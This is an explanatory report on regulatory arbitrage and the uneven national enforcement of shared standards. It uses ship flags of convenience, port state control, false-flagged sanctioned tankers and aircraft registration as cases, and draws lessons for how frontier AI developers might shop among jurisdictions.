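# Regulatory arbitrage, flags of convenience and uneven national implementation of shared standards

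## How firms and states escape a standard they share

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under a lighter rule or a weaker enforcer, while changing little of its economic substance. For example, a shipowner in one country registers a vessel in another, or a bank records a loan on the books of a distant subsidiary. In *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Murray (2026) traces the term to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation and finds that writers have since broadened it so much that they barely agree on what it covers.

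Regulatory arbitrage matters for safety because many safety rules are shared standards, which several states agree on and each must then write into its own law and enforce. A firm can look for the state that does this least thoroughly. Whether AI companies would do so is an open question in AI policy. It concerns frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) used to train and run those models.

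### Agreed between states, enforced within them

States negotiate standards jointly when one state's lax regulation harms another or when differing rules hinder trade. They enforce them separately because inspectors, courts and the power to fine belong to national governments, which rarely hand them over. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) describes this division in AI, where bodies such as the UN and the G20 set mostly non-binding principles while enforceable law is national. It considers a single global regulator unlikely because states value their sovereignty so highly. A binding treaty does not ensure enforcement either, because nothing guarantees that states will implement or enforce what they sign, as Bradford (2021) pointed out in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about European regulation.

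Some governments never wanted the standard they adopted. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002), a survey of how globalisation affects national rules, reports the political scientist Beth Simmons's account of money laundering. She argues that large financial centres suffer when other jurisdictions let dirty money in, while those jurisdictions have no incentive to stop it and may even profit. The large centres therefore press international institutions to force anti-laundering rules on everyone else. A government that adopts a standard under such pressure has a reason to do the minimum to implement it.

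A state can fall short in implementation, which means writing the shared standard into national law, in full or in weakened form, or in enforcement, which means inspecting, supervising and penalising those whom the law covers. The states that agreed Basel III, a standard for the capital that banks must hold against their risk-weighted assets (assets scaled by estimated risk), delayed and diluted it when implementing it. A state with an open registry, a national register that accepts foreign-owned ships or aircraft, could copy every ship-safety convention into its statutes and still inspect few of the ships that fly its flag. Weak enforcement is harder to prove than weak implementation because it shows up only in inspection records, fines and accidents, not in the statute. Vogel and Kagan mention Porter's argument that rapidly industrialising countries were leaving their environmental laws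 unenforced for fear of losing business to other poor countries, but add that it came with no systematic evidence.

Practice can also vary under a single legal text. Under the EU's AI Act, member states run regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which a company tests a product with the authorities. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that developers may choose whichever national sandbox looks least stringent, though this is a forecast rather than an observation.

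### Four ways out

A firm that wants a lighter regime has four routes, which differ mainly in how much has to move.

An owner can change where a ship is registered without changing much else. A ship under a flag of convenience is registered in a state with which its owner has little connection, chosen for lower cost or lighter oversight, and it still carries the same cargo between the same ports. Companies do something similar when they incorporate. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) borrows an example from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in which a company that would run best under Delaware corporate law incorporates in Bermuda to save tax.

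Large banking groups can change which of their legal entities records a trade or loan on its balance sheet. This booking entity may be far from the staff who arranged the deal. Other companies do the same with profits. According to Pollman, Apple put billions of dollars into subsidiaries that exploited differences between US and Irish law, and when Irish officials cracked down, it turned to Jersey in the Channel Islands, which didn't require any engineers or customers to move there.

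Moving the activity itself usually costs more, especially for something like a data centre, but some activities are easy to move. One example is an initial coin offering, a public sale of new crypto tokens. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) argues that when US securities enforcement became more threatening in July 2017, issuers could credibly shift their sales to Europe, because buyers anywhere could take part and relocation was potentially cheap.

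The last route is for a firm to stay put and persuade its home state, where it has its headquarters or origin, to delay or weaken the rule. A delay helps every firm the rule covers, including those that never considered leaving, whereas a new flag helps only one ship. The EU's AI Act is an example of such a delay. On 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply, a new regulation pushed them back to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had only bought itself time. The US government also applied pressure. When the European Commission proposed the pause, US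 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials it did not go far enough and tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to further digital reforms, according to CEPA, a policy institute. This evidence does not show that developers would have left Europe if the deadline had held.

All four routes can be lawful. In arbitrage, a firm chooses which rule applies to it and obeys that rule, whereas evasion means breaking a rule that applies, usually while hiding the fact. The line between the two is blurry enough that the legal scholar Leo Katz coined "avoision" for conduct that might be either. The ride-hailing company Uber, Pollman's main example, did some of both. It classed its drivers as independent contractors, an arguable reading of the law that spared it the costs of employing them. It also built Greyball, software that showed investigating officials a fake version of the app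 and blocked them from booking rides.

Lawful arbitrage is also hard to exhaust. When traders exploit a price difference between two markets, their trading closes it. Partnoy (2019) observes in *The Law of Two Prices* that regulatory arbitrage has no such effect, and that the cost of regulation can keep the prices of equivalent transactions apart. When one firm leaves to avoid a rule, the next firm therefore still has as much to gain by leaving.

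### When a move pays

Fleischer's test, which Pollman quotes, is that such planning is rational so long as the regulatory savings outweigh the increase in transaction costs. For a safety standard the test needs one more item, the chance that the move costs the firm a market. A firm then moves if

S > C + (p × V) + M

where S is the yearly saving on compliance, C the extra yearly cost of operating elsewhere, p the probability in a given year of losing a market, V the value of that market to the firm, and M the yearly share of the one-off cost of moving.

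In an invented example, with figures in millions of dollars, a firm that moves saves 10 but takes on extra costs of 2 and a yearly moving cost of 1. It also runs a 5% risk of losing a market worth 100, an expected loss of 5. The costs total 8, so the firm gains 2 by moving. At a 10% risk, the costs would total 13 and the firm would lose 3. It breaks even at 7%. Because the market is worth 100, each percentage point of risk adds 1 to the expected loss, as much as the yearly cost of moving.

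The saving depends on enforcement as well as the text of the law, since a strict rule that nobody enforces costs firms little. It may also be smaller than critics claim. Vogel and Kagan cite David Wheeler of the World Bank, who found that pollution control was a fairly modest cost for most firms, and many studies that found environmental rules had little influence on where companies built.

The extra cost of operating elsewhere includes doing without whatever the permissive state lacks. Pollman lists investment capital, skilled staff, brand value and the personal comforts of executives, and adds that a company that moves for one light rule may have to accept that state's other laws too. On the cost of moving, Debora Spar and David Yoffie, as summarised by Vogel and Kagan, held that multinationals are most likely to lower standards where products or key inputs are homogeneous, differences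 between countries are large, and both sunk costs and transaction costs are minimal. Few industries meet all four conditions.

Neither list includes the loss of a market, but Uber's history shows that it should be counted. In 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew the company's licence in the city, then its most valuable European market. One ground was that companies in the Uber group had used Greyball to evade regulators in other jurisdictions. Uber won the licence back in 2018, for a shorter term than usual and after accepting an independent board to oversee its British business.

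A host state, meaning any other state where the firm operates, books business or sells, can deliberately change the same sum through a market-access rule, which applies to any firm that sells or operates in its territory, wherever the firm is headquartered. A firm that keeps selling there must still comply, so relocating saves it only the costs that the host's rule does not cover. A firm that stops complying raises its own p. The weak point is detection. An essay on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog describes companies that operate from permissive jurisdictions and reach restrictive ones through intermediaries.

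### Which way the standards go

If enough firms make this calculation, governments will notice, and scholars have disagreed for decades about what governments do next. The pessimistic answer is the race to the bottom. *Race to the bottom*, an overview of the idea's history, finds it in Berle and Means's *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) and in a 1933 opinion by the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. William Cary gave it its modern form in a 1974 article about Delaware, the small state where many American companies incorporate. Magnuson (2020) sets out the reasoning in *The Race to the Middle*. States want the fees and taxes that companies bring, and managers decide where to incorporate, so states write laws that favour managers over shareholders. In 2016, company taxes and fees brought Delaware $1.21 billion, 31% of its net budgetary revenue. The prediction holds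 only if firms can move cheaply, states want them, and the harm falls on people who have no say in the move.

Without that last condition, the prediction reverses. Ralph Winter argued in 1977 that competition between states improves corporate law, and Richard Revesz made a similar case for environmental law in 1992. If managers cheat shareholders, or a factory pollutes the town where its employees live, those people will lobby or leave, and the company will come to prefer a state with better rules. In this "race to the top", the top is the best level of regulation, which need not be the strictest. Magnuson himself expects states to copy what most other states already do, because firms like familiar law and a tested rule carries less risk.

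The evidence for a race to the bottom is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and finance. A race requires that firms move in response to regulation and that governments set their rules to influence those moves; they found that both hold "only in rare circumstances". Usually domestic politics produces different rules in different places, and the differences persist. Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, tested the theory on environmental data for 24 countries from 1970 to 2005 and found a clear race to the top. Vogel and Kagan concede, however, that standards can rise everywhere and still end up lower than citizens would like, because governments fear losing business even where the fear is groundless.

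David Vogel described a different mechanism in *Trading Up* (1995), the California effect, by which a large market's strict rules spread to other places. His example, which Josephson quotes at length in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, was car emissions. A 1970 law let California set tighter limits than the rest of the United States. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to California's level and again let California set stricter ones, and by 1994 twelve eastern states were asking to adopt California's newer standard. Manufacturers that must build a clean car for a large market save money by building the same car for everyone. They then have reason to want the strict rule at home, where it burdens their rivals.

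Vogel and Kagan give four conditions for the effect. The strict market must be large relative to the lax one, it must be an important export market with significantly stricter rules, compliance must be cheap relative to the value of access, and the rule should concern the product, not the process that made it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf illustrates the last condition with steel. A bar from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from a bar from a clean one, so the buyer's country cannot easily regulate the furnace. Even for pollution, the effect may be narrower than the car example suggests. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined the cost of US states' pollution controls between 1977 and 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role.

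Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, applies the idea to the European Union. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions: a large domestic market, the capacity to regulate, a willingness to enforce strict rules, an inelastic target, and non-divisibility. A target is inelastic if it cannot leave the jurisdiction, which is true of consumers in Europe but not of capital. Production is non-divisible when a firm cannot legally, technically or profitably keep different standards for different markets. When all five conditions hold, companies voluntarily follow the EU rule worldwide (the de facto effect), and some then lobby their own governments to adopt it (the de jure effect).

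Non-divisibility is the condition most likely to fail for software, because a website can detect where a visitor is and behave accordingly. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) measured 525 popular websites from several countries and found 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when the visit came from Germany or Spain than when it came from outside the EU. About 28% of the sites showed cookie banners everywhere, but another group showed them mainly to visitors from the EU.

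There is little evidence of this effect for AI so far. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one provider, the French company Mistral, explicitly mentioned the AI Act in its privacy documents, although privacy policies are narrow evidence and the Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply. Josephson thinks the effect depends on what the rule targets. He estimates about an 80% chance of a California effect for rules on training data, which enters a model early and is expensive to separate out. He estimates about 20% for rules triggered by the amount of compute used in training, partly because a developer could sell Californians a version of the model saved before it crossed the threshold. These estimates are one author's judgement, but they closely follow Bradford's reasoning.

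### Arbitrage or fragmentation

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a series of choices by governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law beyond its borders. Companies may eventually withdraw from the market, as Google did from China over censorship.

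Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025) identifies a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation when many governments regulate at once. If states keep their own rules and tolerate some activity escaping them, firms can shop among jurisdictions. If states instead apply their own rules to everything that reaches their territory, they push firms to build a separate product for each market or abandon some markets, and firms lose the savings from building one model for the whole world. Harmonisation would ease both problems, but states with different interests will struggle to agree on it, so the article predicts that any harmonisation will form around clubs of like-minded countries.

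Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term because governments now treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. They expect states to insist on independence over compute infrastructure and training data and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. Even if some states formed a club, those outside it could still offer a lighter regime. How much a developer would gain from that regime depends largely on p (whether the club's members would shut out a model trained under it) and V (how much of the developer's revenue comes from those members).

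## Ships registered in states their owners have no tie to

The term "flag of convenience" comes from merchant shipping, which remains the largest case of a business that changes its registration and little else. A ship that trades internationally needs a nationality, which it gets by registering in a state its owner chooses. That state then has the main responsibility for the ship's safety, its pollution and the treatment of its crew.

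### From Panama to Liberia

Panama was the first country to make a business of registering foreign-owned ships. In 1922 an American company moved two passenger liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, to Panama's flag so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. A 1925 law opened the register to foreigners generally, and oil companies and Greek shipowners followed, mainly to save on wages and taxes. Between 1939 and 1941 the US government encouraged owners to move ships to Panama's flag so that they could supply Britain, which American neutrality law forbade US-flagged ships to do.

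Liberia's registry was an American project from the start. Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, promoted it, American lawyers drafted the maritime law of 1948 with advice from the oil industry, and an office in New York registered the ships. The first ship registered, in 1949, belonged to the Greek owner Stavros Niarchos. Within twenty years Liberia had the largest registered fleet in the world. Private companies in Virginia now run both its registry and that of the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state which opened its registry later.

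Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands still have the largest registries. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a set of statistics from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists their fleets on 1 January 2026 at 447 million, 350 million and 318 million deadweight tons. Those are roughly 18%, 14% and 13% of a world fleet of 2.5 billion tons. The top five registries, which include Singapore and Hong Kong, held 58%. Ownership is quite different, with Greek companies owning 397 million tons, Chinese companies 377 million and Japanese companies 243 million. *Flags of Convenience*, a critique by the campaign group NGO Shipbreaking Platform, cites an older UNCTAD estimate that almost 73% of the fleet sails under the flag of a country other than its owner's.

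Changing flag is quick and cheap. In the inequality from the previous section, C (the extra cost of operating elsewhere) and M (the cost of moving) are both close to zero for a ship, so an owner mainly weighs the saving, S, against the expected loss from losing access to a market, p × V. Shipping is therefore where arbitrage should be most likely to make standards ineffective.

### The genuine link

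Article 91 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets every state set its own conditions for granting nationality to ships. It also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship but does not define the term.

Article 94 requires a flag state to effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. The state must keep a register, apply its law to the master and crew, have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, ensure that the officers are competent, and hold an inquiry after serious accidents. The state's rules must conform to generally accepted international ones, chiefly the conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Most flag states delegate the surveys to classification societies, private bodies such as DNV and Lloyd's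 Register, which port inspectors call "recognised organisations" when they act for a flag state.

Guinea once argued that it could ignore a ship's flag if the ship had no real link to the flag state. In October 1997 it arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but a Cypriot company owned it, a Scottish firm managed it, a Swiss firm had chartered it and its crew was Ukrainian. Saint Vincent took the case to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, so Saint Vincent had no claim to bring.

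In *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999), ITLOS rejected that argument, largely because of the drafting history. In 1956 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had proposed that other states need recognise a ship's nationality only if a genuine link existed. The states that wrote the 1958 Convention on the High Seas kept the duty to have a link but left out the sentence on recognition, and the 1982 convention followed them. Article 94 also lets a state with clear grounds to believe that a flag state is not controlling a ship report the facts to that flag state, which must investigate and, if appropriate, act. It does not let the reporting state disregard the flag. The tribunal concluded that the link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and gives other states no criterion for challenging a registration. It also found that Guinea had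 not proved that the link was missing.

The remedy therefore lies with the state that has failed. The ruling can still be defended, because if each coastal state could decide for itself which registrations were real, no ship could rely on its flag outside its owner's home waters. *From flags of convenience to flags of deceit*, a recent article on the nationality of ships, argues for an exception that would let other states refuse to recognise the flag of a state that knowingly takes in fleets of badly maintained or illicit ships and is unwilling, rather than unable, to control them. No international court has adopted this exception.

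States tried to define the link between a ship and its flag state in a 1986 UN convention on the registration of ships, but it has never entered into force. It needs 40 parties with a quarter of the world's tonnage, and much of that tonnage is registered in states whose business the convention would damage. IMO conventions also take effect only when states with a set share of the fleet have ratified them. As NGO Shipbreaking Platform complains, an owner who picks a flag also helps to pick which governments have influence when the shared standard is written. The group says that Panama and the Marshall Islands backed the industry in weakening attempts to hold owners accountable for how their ships are scrapped.

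### What happens in port

A foreign government that cannot challenge a ship's flag can still inspect the ship in port. The ship is then on the government's own territory, and the IMO's conventions allow inspectors to check it against the shared standard whatever flag it flies. This practice, called port state control, is a market-access rule in the sense of the previous section, with the port as the market.

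In Europe and Canada, 27 maritime authorities coordinate ship inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU. They suspended a 28th member, Russia, in May 2022. A shared database gives each ship a risk profile based on its age and type, its inspection history, and the records of its flag, its recognised organisation and the company that runs it. A high-risk ship is due for inspection about every six months, while a low-risk ship can go two years or more.

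The inspector boards, reads the certificates and walks round the ship. If something looks wrong, the inspector examines the ship in more detail, which may include anything from fire doors and lifeboats to the crew's contracts. The owner must correct ordinary faults by a deadline. If a fault is a clear hazard, the inspector detains the ship until it is repaired. The owner pays for the repairs, and the detention delays the cargo. Repeated detentions, or failure to go to the agreed repair yard, lead to a ban from every port in the group.

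The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 of them (60%), detained the ship in 688 (4.18%) and issued 19 bans. The detention rate was 2.99% in 2019 and has stayed high since the pandemic. Inspectors target riskier ships, so the rate overstates how bad the average visiting ship is. The Paris authorities found no particular kind of fault behind the increase.

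Every result also counts towards the record of the ship's flag. The group publishes a white, a grey and a black list, based on three years of inspections, for every flag with at least 30 of them. It does not simply rank flags by detention rate. It sets 7% as the allowable rate and asks whether a flag's detentions differ from that by more than chance would explain:

black limit = N × p + 0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

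white limit = N × p − 0.5 − z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

Here N is the number of inspections, p is the allowable rate of 0.07 (unrelated to the p of the relocation inequality) and z is 1.645, which corresponds to 95% certainty. Ships registered in Panama had 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025, so a 7% rate would mean 401 detentions. The margin is about 32, which sets the limits at 433 for the black list and 369 for the white list. Panama's ships had 338 detentions, which put it on the white list.

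The current lists, in use since 1 July 2026, have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. The three largest open registries are all white. The table shows their figures with a few others for comparison. The percentages are calculated from the counts in the Paris MoU report.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Share detained | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
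| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| India | 45 | 1 | 2.2% | Grey |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

A flag can make the white list with an above-average detention rate, because the 7% yardstick is well above the actual average. In 2025 alone, Panama (5.4%) and Liberia (4.7%) did worse than average and the Marshall Islands (3.3%) did better. The number of inspections also matters. South Korea and India are grey despite lower detention rates than Panama's, because a flag with few inspections must have hardly any detentions before chance can be ruled out. These differences are small next to the gap between the big open registries and the small ones at the bottom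 of the black list, where inspectors detain ships in a quarter to a third of inspections.

The lists matter to owners because a ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is white-listed and its flag state has been through an IMO audit. Ships under poorly rated flags therefore face more inspections and delays. A registry that wants customers who trade with Europe has to keep detentions of its ships low.

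### Whether standards raced to the bottom

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre tested the idea of a race to the bottom on shipping. She compared how far open registries and traditional maritime states had adopted international safety, environmental and labour standards, and traced what had pushed the registries to change. New registries tended to open with low standards. As the registries grew, port inspectors, unions and fisheries bodies found ways to exclude their ships from something the owners valued, and the registries raised their standards to regain access. Meanwhile, some traditional states set up cheaper second registers of their own to stop owners leaving. DeSombre called the outcome a race to the middle. Magnuson uses the same phrase for corporate law, but in shipping the threat of exclusion drives the outcome.

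Inspectors target ships partly by flag and classification society, so an owner might change either one to attract less attention. An average across all owners can hide those who do. In *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff (2011) looked for them in six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships. They used a bivariate probit model, which estimates the probabilities of a change of flag and a change of society together and allows for a link between the two. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change both, and so were ships that had changed before.

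This evidence is consistent with some owners changing flags to avoid scrutiny, but it doesn't prove that they do, because a worn-out ship is also more likely to be sold, and a new owner often brings a new flag. The evidence also doesn't show that registries lowered their standards to attract such ships.

Two other studies suggest that flag-hopping may not help an owner much. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, broke down what contributes to a detention. The ship's age accounted for 40%, its recognised organisation for 31% and the place of inspection for 17%, which leaves 12% for everything else, including the flag. Changing flag leaves the ship's age unchanged. Changing classification society may help an owner more, although the 31% could equally mean that poor ships end up with lenient societies. *On the effectiveness of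 port state control inspections*, by the same researchers, examined Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001. Among 874 repeat inspections, inspectors reported 63% fewer deficiencies than they had the time before. The drop is large, though part of it is probably statistical, since a ship inspected on an unusually bad day will tend to look better on the next visit.

The clearest sign that port access holds standards up is that owners turn to lax flags when they no longer need it. According to NGO Shipbreaking Platform, the flags of Saint Kitts and Nevis, Comoros and Palau are unpopular during a ship's working life but very popular for its last voyage, to the South Asian beaches where workers break ships up by hand. These registries sell cheap short-term packages for that voyage and do not require even a shell company. All three are on the Paris black list. A ship on its way to be scrapped will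 never call at Rotterdam again, so V is zero and its owner takes the cheapest flag available. The group campaigns against beaching and is not neutral, but the pattern it describes is what the inequality predicts.

At the other end of the market, Panama has set age limits for ships and removed tankers in the "shadow fleet", ageing vessels of obscure ownership that carry sanctioned oil. Lloyd's List, the shipping newspaper, reported that Panama's fleet shrank by 1.9% as a result. Panama was still on the Paris grey list at the time and has since moved up to the white list. This is roughly the opposite of a race to the bottom, since Panama gave up fee-paying customers to protect its rating.

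### Crews

The International Transport Workers' Federation, a global union body, has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948, mainly because of their effect on labour. An owner who leaves the home flag also leaves behind the home country's wages, unions and courts, and a sailor with a grievance must take it to a small, distant state or to the private company that runs its register. The federation, as quoted by NGO Shipbreaking Platform, describes a "rush to the bottom" in which registries cut fees and regulation while owners look for the cheapest way to run a ship.

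The registries and their customers answer with performance data. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, scores flag states on 19 criteria, including detentions and whether they have ratified IMO and labour conventions. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama) each had at most one negative mark, as did China, Greece and Japan. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026), an admiring trade-press account, credits the leading registries with "compliance, predictable pricing and White List performance".

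Port inspection results partly support each side. Breaches of the Maritime Labour Convention, the shared standard for seafarers' conditions, made up about a fifth of deficiencies in the Paris figures for 2025. Most concerned health protection and medical care, or accommodation and food. Results on pay were better. During a three-month campaign on wages and employment agreements in late 2024, inspectors checked 3,863 ships and detained 30, or 0.78%, for faults in that area.

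The union's main objection is to low wages, which neither figure measures. An inspector can check that a sailor has a contract and that the owner has paid what it promises, but a ship breaks no shared rule by paying far less than a Norwegian or American crew would earn. Ports have largely closed the gap in safety, where states agreed on a standard. They cannot close the gap in wages above the convention's minimum, and low crew wages remain one of the main savings from an open registry.

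### Flags that no state granted

Tankers under Western sanctions have trouble finding a reputable registry that will keep them. Panama expelled many, and Cameroon, whose register had grown large, has begun removing them too. Some owners now sail unregistered tankers under a false flag, claiming the nationality of a state that never granted it.

*Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026), an IMO statement published by The Maritime Executive, describes how fraudsters build a convincing website, forge certificates and pose as agents of a maritime administration, sometimes in a country that runs no international registry. Zimbabwe and the Kyrgyz Republic, both landlocked, have warned the IMO about ships falsely presented as theirs.

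The IMO's database listed 470 falsely flagged ships at the end of 2025, 550 three months later and 580 by August 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*. The figure was 587 on 25 November, and almost 40 states had reported misuse of their flags, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). The database depends on reports, so part of the rise may come from governments looking more closely. Of the 529 ships in an earlier IMO count, 356 belonged to no classification society, according to Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*, so neither a flag state nor a recognised surveyor was checking their hulls.

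Sanctions account for most false flagging. According to The Maritime Executive, the maritime data firm Windward tracked 275 tankers broadcasting the flags of fraudulent registries in the second quarter of 2026 and found that about 90% were under Western sanctions. Windward also judged 62% of the roughly 430 tankers in the Iranian trade to be falsely flagged. FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026) cites a count by another data firm, Kpler, in which the number of ships at risk of using false flags rose from 157 in November 2025 to 354 in October 2026.

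Using a flag of convenience is arbitrage, but flying a false flag is evasion. The *Saiga* ruling protects a registration that a state really granted, however thin the link between ship and state. A ship with a forged certificate has no nationality, so any warship may stop and board it under Article 110 of the Law of the Sea convention. European states have started to board such ships. FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026) summarises a study by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, which found that authorities boarded and detained 13 tankers in European or British waters in the first half of 2026. The study also found that the number of falsely flagged ships in the fleet carrying Russian oil fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026.

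Many owners responded by registering their ships under a real flag. CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) counted 107 ships that joined Russia's registry between January 2025 and June 2026, and the registry grew by 36%. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports that by September, Russian-flagged tankers were carrying 36% of the shadow fleet's oil and Russian warships had begun to escort tankers through the Channel and the Danish straits. The boardings seem to have reduced fraud, but they had much less effect on the trade itself. Sanctioned tankers still carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude in September.

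Port inspection can do very little about such ships if their owners don't need to use the inspecting states' ports. The Paris MoU acknowledges that substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port and so fall outside its system. A tanker can carry oil from the Russian Baltic to Asia without ever facing a Paris MoU inspection. Inspectors in the destination country could detain it under their own regional agreements, but a government that wants the oil has little reason to ask them to. States that regulate AI would have similar difficulty enforcing their rules against a developer with no customers there.

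The shared standard is changing slowly. In April 2026 the IMO's legal committee approved guidelines on checking who is registering a ship (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process*, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and they are least likely to influence fraudulent registries. In May the Paris MoU committee began work on its own response to forged registrations and certificates (MarineLink, *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates*, 2026).

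The nearest coastal state bears the cost of an accident. The *Caroline Bezengi*, a 25-year-old tanker carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman, and its oil has reached the mainland. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) estimates the clean-up cost at $200 million to $500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry because of fraud, and no insurer has come forward.

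## Aircraft registered where nobody inspects them

An aircraft, like a ship, has the nationality of the state where it is registered, and its owner can often choose a state the aircraft never visits. That state must certify that the aircraft is fit to fly, which is hard to do honestly from another continent.

The shared standard is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, which nearly every state has joined. The convention set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, which writes detailed minimum standards into annexes to the treaty and leaves each state to enforce them.

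### What comes with registration

Under Article 17, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it. It cannot be validly registered in more than one state under Article 18, although its owner can move it from one register to another. Article 19 leaves the conditions for registering or transferring an aircraft to each state's own law.

Before an aircraft flies abroad, the state of registry must issue its certificate of airworthiness or validate one from another state (Article 31). It must do the same for the crew's licences (Article 32). Other states must accept these documents if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards (Article 33). Japan, for example, can rely on Bermuda's inspectors and let a Bermudian aircraft land in Tokyo without examining it first.

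Unlike the Law of the Sea convention, the Chicago Convention requires no link between the owner and the state of registry. The United States chooses to reserve its register mainly for American citizens and residents, but another state can lawfully register an aircraft that belongs to a foreigner, flies for a foreign airline and never lands on that state's territory.

Foreign governments have strong control over scheduled airlines, which under Article 6 need a state's permission to fly over or into its territory. An airline with a badly supervised fleet therefore risks losing its routes, which is the p × V of the relocation inequality. According to *Flags of convenience in civil aviation*, a guide for unions by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), the United States and the European Union both shut out carriers on these grounds. The United States audits other countries' safety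 oversight, and the European Union has kept a blacklist since 2006. Charter flights face weaker controls. Article 5 lets aircraft not on scheduled services enter or cross a state without prior permission, though the state can order them to land and set conditions on commercial traffic.

Article 16 also lets a state search a foreign aircraft when it lands or departs, and inspect its documents. In a study of how liberalisation had affected safety, ICAO (2005) noted two practical limits to this power. A valid certificate does not prove that the aircraft is airworthy that day. Also, no rule at the time required an aircraft to carry a copy of its airline's operating certificate, so an inspector might not be able to tell which state was responsible for supervising the flight.

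### Two kinds of flag of convenience

When an airline leases an aircraft registered abroad, two states divide the supervision. The state of the operator licenses the airline and supervises how it flies. The state of registry remains responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness and the crew's licences. An airline that leases aircraft registered in four countries deals with four airworthiness authorities, perhaps none of which has an inspector nearby.

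ICAO distinguished two kinds of flag of convenience among such aircraft. Some owners choose a registry for fiscal reasons, chiefly tax, which need not be dangerous if the states concerned agree on who inspects the aircraft. Others choose a registry because it exercises little or no economic or technical oversight, and ICAO regarded this kind as the major safety problem.

The main remedy for the first kind is Article 83 bis, an amendment to the Chicago Convention that took effect in 1997. If a Brazilian airline leases an Irish-registered aircraft for eight years, Ireland and Brazil can agree to transfer some or all of Ireland's duties for that aircraft to Brazil, including those for airworthiness and crew licences. The aircraft stays on the Irish register, but inspectors who can easily reach it now check it, and Ireland is no longer responsible for the duties it has transferred. Other states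 must respect the transfer once they have direct notice of it or ICAO has published it.

Transfer agreements under Article 83 bis are optional. By March 2005 ICAO knew of 114 such agreements, involving only 34 states, and numerous aircraft were still under split supervision. A transfer also helps only if the receiving state can supervise the aircraft. ICAO audited 181 states between 1999 and 2004 and found deficiencies in many of them, and many of those deficiencies remained when it checked again. ICAO's staff nevertheless judged the existing rules "generally adequate" and mainly urged states to use and enforce them.

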